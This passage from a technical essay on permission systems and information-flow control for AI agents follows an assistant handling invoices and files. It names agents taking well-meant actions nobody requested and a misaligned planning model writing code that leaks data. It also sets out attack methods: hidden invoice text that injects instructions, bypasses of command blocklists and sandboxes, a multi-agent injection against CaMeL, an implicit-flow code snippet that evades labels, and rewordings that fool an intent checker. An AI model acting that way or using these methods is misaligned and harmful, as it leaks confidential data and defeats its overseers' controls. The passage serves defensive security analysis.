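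This reduces the number of prompts, but someone has to decide what counts as risky. Even reading a file can be risky, since reading the salary list is the first step in leaking it. Lists of dangerous commands are also easy to get around. Rashidi reports a test of 1,709 such lists from public software projects, where between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the method. A system that asks for approval only when a command is on a list would have the same weakness.

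Remembering the user's answers also reduces the number of prompts. MiniScope offers four choices: allow once, allow for this session, always allow, and don't allow. In the simulation, the user who always chose "always allow" had to answer only the first few requests, but the agent then had permanent permission for everything it had asked for, which amounts to a standing policy. Limiting permission to one session keeps more of the benefit of temporary rules but requires more prompts.

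Another approach is to show the user example requests instead of code. For Maya's email, the screen might show that the assistant may send a message to the supplier, may not attach the invoice, and may copy the message to other people. The last example would immediately reveal that the rule doesn't limit the "cc" field. A solver could choose the examples, since it can find a call that a new rule permits and the old one didn't. The 14 people who judged AutoCedar's policies also worked from particular requests, but they were comparing finished policies, not approving access while trying to get a job done.

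The examples have to be well chosen. A screen that showed only the supplier's address would make the rule look safe, and a long list would again give the approver too much to read. The screen should probably show one ordinary request and one or two of the most harmful requests that the rule permits.

Software can also make the decision. The simplest version refuses every expansion. This gave the lowest rate of successful attacks among Progent's fully automatic settings, but an assistant that finds it needs another tool halfway through a job can't get it. Approving every expansion avoids that problem, but protection against attacks then depends entirely on the first rule and any later changes that narrow it.

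A language model could decide whether to approve each change. Zhu and colleagues suggest using models to predict what a user would approve, though they consider current predictions unreliable. Such a model needs the same isolation as the rule-writer. If it reads the invoice to judge whether a new address is reasonable, an attacker can use text in the invoice to persuade it. It could instead compare the proposed change with Maya's original request and the supplier register, approve what clearly matches, and leave the rest for her to decide.

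For files, it may be better to rely less on advance approval. The same review of misuse reports proposed holding an agent's changes in a separate staging area and keeping snapshots of earlier versions. Maya could then check 40 renamed files together at the end of the job and restore any that were wrong, which is easier than judging 40 requests in advance. This doesn't work for the supplier's email, because she can't take back the total once the assistant has sent it.

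## Harm done within the permissions granted

The temporary rule for Maya's invoice email limited the recipient and the attachments but not the text. The gap matters because the main security argument for structured permissions is that they still work when the model doesn't. South and colleagues argue that even if an agent is tricked or misaligned, its resource permissions constrain the harm it can do. A stronger version of the claim, that such an agent can do no harm at all, would need four premises:

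1. Every route to the resource passes an enforcement point, such as the file service's check of a token.
2. Something other than the model makes the decision.
3. The rule permits no harmful request.
4. No combination of permitted requests produces a harmful result.

South and colleagues don't claim this much, but the four premises help to locate the harm that permissions leave possible.

### Routes around the check

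The file service checks the assistant's token on every request, so the first premise can hold by design inside that service. But suppose the assistant runs on Maya's laptop, which keeps a synchronised copy of projectAlpha, including financials2023. The assistant may be able to open that copy through the operating system, in which case the file service receives no request to refuse.

Companies can close such routes by isolating the agent's program, but isolation software has flaws too. Rashidi confirmed that the US national vulnerability database lists four relevant flaws, all since patched. One let a program escape from a container, a sealed-off environment for running software, and reach the host computer's files. Two affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks users whether they trust a project before it starts work. One of these let some versions run the project's code before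 the user answered, and the other let a malicious project send out data, including API keys, before the user had confirmed trust.

At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, entrants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that manipulated the model's output without crossing a security boundary.

In 2026, agents also reached real systems that nobody had granted them access to. Credentials alone don't prevent this, because a token limits what a service will do for the holder but doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw or finding someone else's password. The first premise therefore depends on the whole installation, including its network restrictions and any stray copies of data and keys.

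### A decision the model can't change

The second premise is the easiest to guarantee. Suppose hidden text in an invoice leads the assistant to request the salary list, supposedly to check a price. The policy engine denies the request regardless of the assistant's reasons.

Tests support this separation. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that when attackers adapted to a defence, enforcing rules outside the model generally held up better than using classifiers to detect malicious text.

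The premise fails if a model that has read the invoice can widen the access rule. A company can prevent this by designing its system to keep untrusted text away from whatever writes the rules.

### Harmful requests under a correct rule

The third premise can fail because of an error in the written rule, but it can also fail when the rule matches Maya's wishes exactly. She wants the assistant to edit the project plans. A rule that lets it correct a spelling mistake also lets it change a delivery date from 3 March to 13 March, because both edits involve the same agent, action and file.

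An agent can do harm within its permissions even when there is no attacker. In one study in Rashidi's survey, agents took well-meant actions that nobody had requested, at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. None of the access-control papers in the survey addresses this behaviour. For example, while drafting the status report, Maya's assistant might decide to merge her old letters into one file. Its permission to write in the correspondence folder would allow this.

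Whether an agent can do harm within its permissions depends on its job. An agent that is only allowed to read a public price list can hardly make a harmful request, but one that edits records or pays bills can.

### Two permitted steps that disclose a plan

Suppose the assistant may read project files and email registered suppliers. One file contains a confidential plan to replace the current supplier in January. That supplier's latest invoice includes hidden text asking for a summary of next year's purchasing plans. The assistant makes two requests:

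| Request | Reason the rule permits it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the purchasing plan | The status report draws on the project plans | permit |
| Email the current supplier | The supplier is on the company's register | permit |

Both decisions are correct under the rules, but the supplier now knows that it is about to lose the contract and can raise its prices until the contract ends. The policy engine processes a file request and an email request, but it doesn't detect that text from the file is now in the email.

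Removing either permission would prevent the leak but also stop useful work. The number of possible leaks grows much faster than the number of permissions. An assistant that can read 200 files and write to 30 suppliers has 230 permissions, which allow 6,000 pairings of a file with a recipient, and few administrators would review them one by one.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about software that isolates an agent, observing that if the agent may send email, an injected instruction can still get sensitive data out in a plausible message. The leak could also happen without an attack. If the supplier asks whether to expect more orders next year, an assistant trying to be helpful might answer.

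The fourth premise therefore holds only for some sets of permissions. It would hold here if the assistant could read only files that every supplier is allowed to see, but then it couldn't write Maya's report.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control addresses this problem by tracking data after an agent has read it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes systems that record where information came from, how it moves and whether it may influence a sensitive action. These systems use confidentiality labels to record who may learn a value and integrity labels to record how far to trust its source.

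When software combines several values, the result inherits all their restrictions. Let readers(x) be the set of people who may see x. For an email whose text draws on sources x₁ to xₙ:

```
readers(text) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)
send only if the recipient is in readers(text)
```

The project team and the supplier may both read the supplier's invoice, but only the team may read the purchasing plan. Only the team may therefore read a message based on both, and the software refuses to send it to the supplier. It will send the supplier a message containing only the invoice total. The software checks a message's sources rather than its wording, so it also blocks a paraphrase of the plan.

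CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to AI agents. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted material. CaMeL would handle the request "Send the supplier last month's invoice total" as follows.

1. A planning model reads Maya's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program in Python that finds the invoice, extracts the total and sends the email.
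2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the total, it calls a second model that reads the invoice but has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and carries these labels over to anything the program computes from it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy to the values and their labels.

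Hidden text in the invoice can't add a step, because the planning model never reads it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later extension of the system, points out that the text can still change the value the second model returns.

The fixed program prevents an invoice from redirecting the assistant. The policy is still needed in case the program itself moves data somewhere it shouldn't go, either because Maya's request was careless or because the planning model is misaligned. For example, only step 4 would stop a program written to email the purchasing plan to the supplier.

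### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The researchers asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. One agent read the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email those details to an outside address.

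The instruction didn't change that agent's program or the coordinator's, but the coordinator inserted the summary into the sentence it sent to the third agent, which handled messages. The third agent's planning model treated the whole sentence as its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general version of this result for hierarchies in which one agent calls another as a tool and at least one tool returns untrusted data. If users can make a reasonable range of requests, some request will let that data change an agent's plan, even if every agent is secure by itself. Maya's assistant could cause this by copying a line from an invoice into its instructions to the invoice agent.

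The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each handover two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data with its labels, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read that data. The assistant could then tell the invoice agent to "check the attached invoice" without letting the invoice's text become part of the instruction.

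### Security gained and work lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models:

| Successful attacks | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

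The GPT-5.5 result doesn't show that the model is immune. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and that in a large separate test, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model.

The agents completed fewer tasks with the protection. On 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

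These tests ran with all data-flow policies switched off, including the one that would protect Maya's purchasing plan. So they measured whether an attacker could add a step to an agent's plan, not whether confidential data could leave through a permitted step.

Enforcing that rule may make an agent much less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Banking may be a particularly hard case, since payment details often come from documents that the system doesn't trust, but the result suggests that the part of CaMeL that prevents leaks reduces its usefulness more than the rest does.

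CaMeL also has difficulty with jobs that can't be planned in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and that include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page asking the agent to log in first. CaMeL was far less useful on these tasks. If Maya asks her assistant to do whatever the supplier's email requests, the planning model has little information to base a plan on, because it isn't allowed to read the email.

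In the tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt. It needs a description of each tool's output in advance, because the planning model has to write code for data it will never see. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider writing these descriptions a modest amount of work, which a company does once for each set of tools.

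### Leaks that the labels miss

Labels protect data only where the software tracks them. Garby and colleagues describe a way to leak a secret through CaMeL without copying any of it. Applied to Maya's plan, the program would look like this:

```
tell = True
tmp  = True
if plan.drops_supplier: tmp = False
if tmp: tell = False
if tell: send_email("sales@supplier.example", "Thursday is fine.")
```

If the plan drops the supplier, the third line sets "tmp" to False and CaMeL labels it confidential. The fourth line then does nothing, so "tell" remains True and is never labeled. CaMeL detects no confidential data and sends the email. If the plan keeps the supplier, "tell" becomes False and no email goes out. A supplier who knew the code could learn the decision from whether the email arrived. CaMeL would block a simpler program that tested the plan and sent the email in one step.

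An invoice couldn't easily add this code, because the planning model doesn't read invoices. But a misaligned planning model could write it, and the original claim is meant to cover misalignment too.

Garby and colleagues found a second leak in the ordinary code around the interpreter. This code retries failed programs without tracking labels, and each attempt reveals whether the policy blocked it. One attempt reveals very little, but a program that could keep trying could extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

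LLMbda is a proposed programming language in which every value has a label and every operation passes it on. A computer-checked proof shows that secret data can't affect what an outsider sees, except through whether the program finishes. The code must explicitly state any exception a user wants, so an auditor can find it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the LLMbda agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. With its own checks on throughout, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks off. This is encouraging, though it covers only one kind of work.

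The proof also assumes that the labels are right. If nobody marks the purchasing plan as confidential, the software will work as designed and still let the plan reach the supplier.

Data can also leak in a later request. The assistant might summarise the plan in a note on Monday and use the note in an email on Thursday, after the first program has ended. *SPA* (2026) addresses such leaks by keeping labels on saved results from one request to the next. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes enforcing data-flow rules in the underlying data systems instead of in the agent, so that one set of rules would cover every agent that uses the data.

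### The right supplier and the wrong amount

A single permitted action can cause harm, even without a leak. Suppose the company lets the assistant pay registered suppliers up to $5,000 per invoice. The assistant pays $4,180 on a registered supplier's $1,480 invoice, either because it misread the figure or because hidden text gave a false total. The rule allows this payment because the supplier is registered and the amount is under $5,000.

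Tracking where data came from can protect some details of a payment. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites an altered recipient address as one attack that CaMeL's checks can block. Similarly, AgentCap's gateway refuses an account number that appears only in an invoice.

Amounts are harder to control by source, because they are supposed to come from the invoice. A policy that refused every amount taken from an invoice would stop the assistant from paying any bills. The $4,180 is correctly labeled "from the supplier's invoice", but the figure could still be wrong.

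The company needs a second record for comparison, such as the order:

```
permit payment when payee  == order.supplier
               and  amount == order.total
```

Ordinary software can apply this rule and would refuse to pay the $4,180. The rule works only if the assistant can't change the order, and it would block a legitimate invoice that included a delivery charge. An electricity bill has no order to match, so the company might compare it with previous months and ask a person to check anything unusual. A signed record of the payment would help investigators afterwards, but preventing the harm requires a separate control before the payment is released, a point Liu and Yu make about outputs in general.

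### Asking a second model about intent

A second model could review each action and ask whether it fits what the user wanted. SentinelAgent does this at each handover between agents. Patil describes three stages:

1. A filter rejects subtasks that contain suspicious words, such as "exfiltrate".
2. A small language model compares the subtask with the user's goal and judges whether they contradict each other.
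3. The model often mistakes a change of topic for a contradiction. The software therefore overrules it if the subtask contains a word such as "verify" or "calculate" and no suspicious words.

The results vary greatly with the wording of the attack:

| Test of the intent check alone | Malicious subtasks caught |
|---|---|
| Government examples, standard model | 1.7% |
| Government examples, after training | 88.3% |
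| Carefully reworded subtasks | 13% |

The 88.3% comes from 190 examples. Patil trained the model on four-fifths of them at a time and tested it on the rest, so the test examples were new to the model but came from the same collection. The result varied by about 8.5 percentage points between rounds. The trained model also wrongly flagged 12.3% of harmless subtasks, which stage 3 then had to correct. An attacker could try to exploit that correction by describing a leak as "verify next year's plans with the supplier".

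On Patil's main benchmark, the check caught only 20 of 150 attacks when it used the standard model. Patil lists 88.3% for the trained model on this benchmark too, but 88.3% of 150 is not a whole number of attacks, even allowing for rounding, so the figure probably comes from the earlier test.

The check wouldn't catch the wrong payment, because it compares descriptions and not amounts. "Pay the supplier's September invoice" fits Maya's request whether the assistant pays $1,480 or $4,180. A reviewer that could see the invoice and the order might notice the difference, but ordinary software can compare the two amounts more reliably.

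It might not catch the leaked plan either, because "Update the supplier on next year's schedule" could describe a routine message or the leak. Patil wrote eight descriptions that each had an innocent and a harmful meaning, and even the trained model gave a neutral verdict on six of them.

Patil accepts that an attack with such wording would succeed if it also passed SentinelAgent's checks on calls and outputs. The intent check serves mainly to stop obvious attacks before an agent receives a token. That is a reasonable use for a second model, provided the model cannot grant access that the rules deny.

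### The case for a smaller reachable area

Defenders of structured permissions can reply that imperfect limits are still useful. Patil argues this about the intent check, noting that an attacker who gets past it can still make only permitted calls, and that the system records them. In a simplified model with 11 possible actions, Patil calculates that an attacker who defeats any one of SentinelAgent's seven protections gains at most one action.

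The restrictions substantially reduce the harm an attack could do to Maya's company. An assistant with her password could expose the salary list, her mail and every other project. The restricted assistant could still leak a purchasing plan to a registered supplier or overpay an invoice, but no single payment could exceed $5,000. The restrictions work even if nobody recognises the attack, so they also protect against new ones. The company can estimate the worst case in advance from the list of files, recipients and payment limits.

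Even according to the reply, the third and fourth premises are often false, which leaves the claim that permissions reduce the loss. Counting actions is a poor measure of that reduction. If an attacker can still make the payment, removing the other ten actions may not help much.

It also concedes that the remaining risk is hard to remove, because the job needs the remaining permissions. Within those permissions, the company depends on the model behaving well or on further controls, such as data labels and the comparison with orders. If a leak of the purchasing plan would do too much harm, the safest choice is to keep the plan away from any agent that writes to suppliers and any other agent that could pass its contents on.
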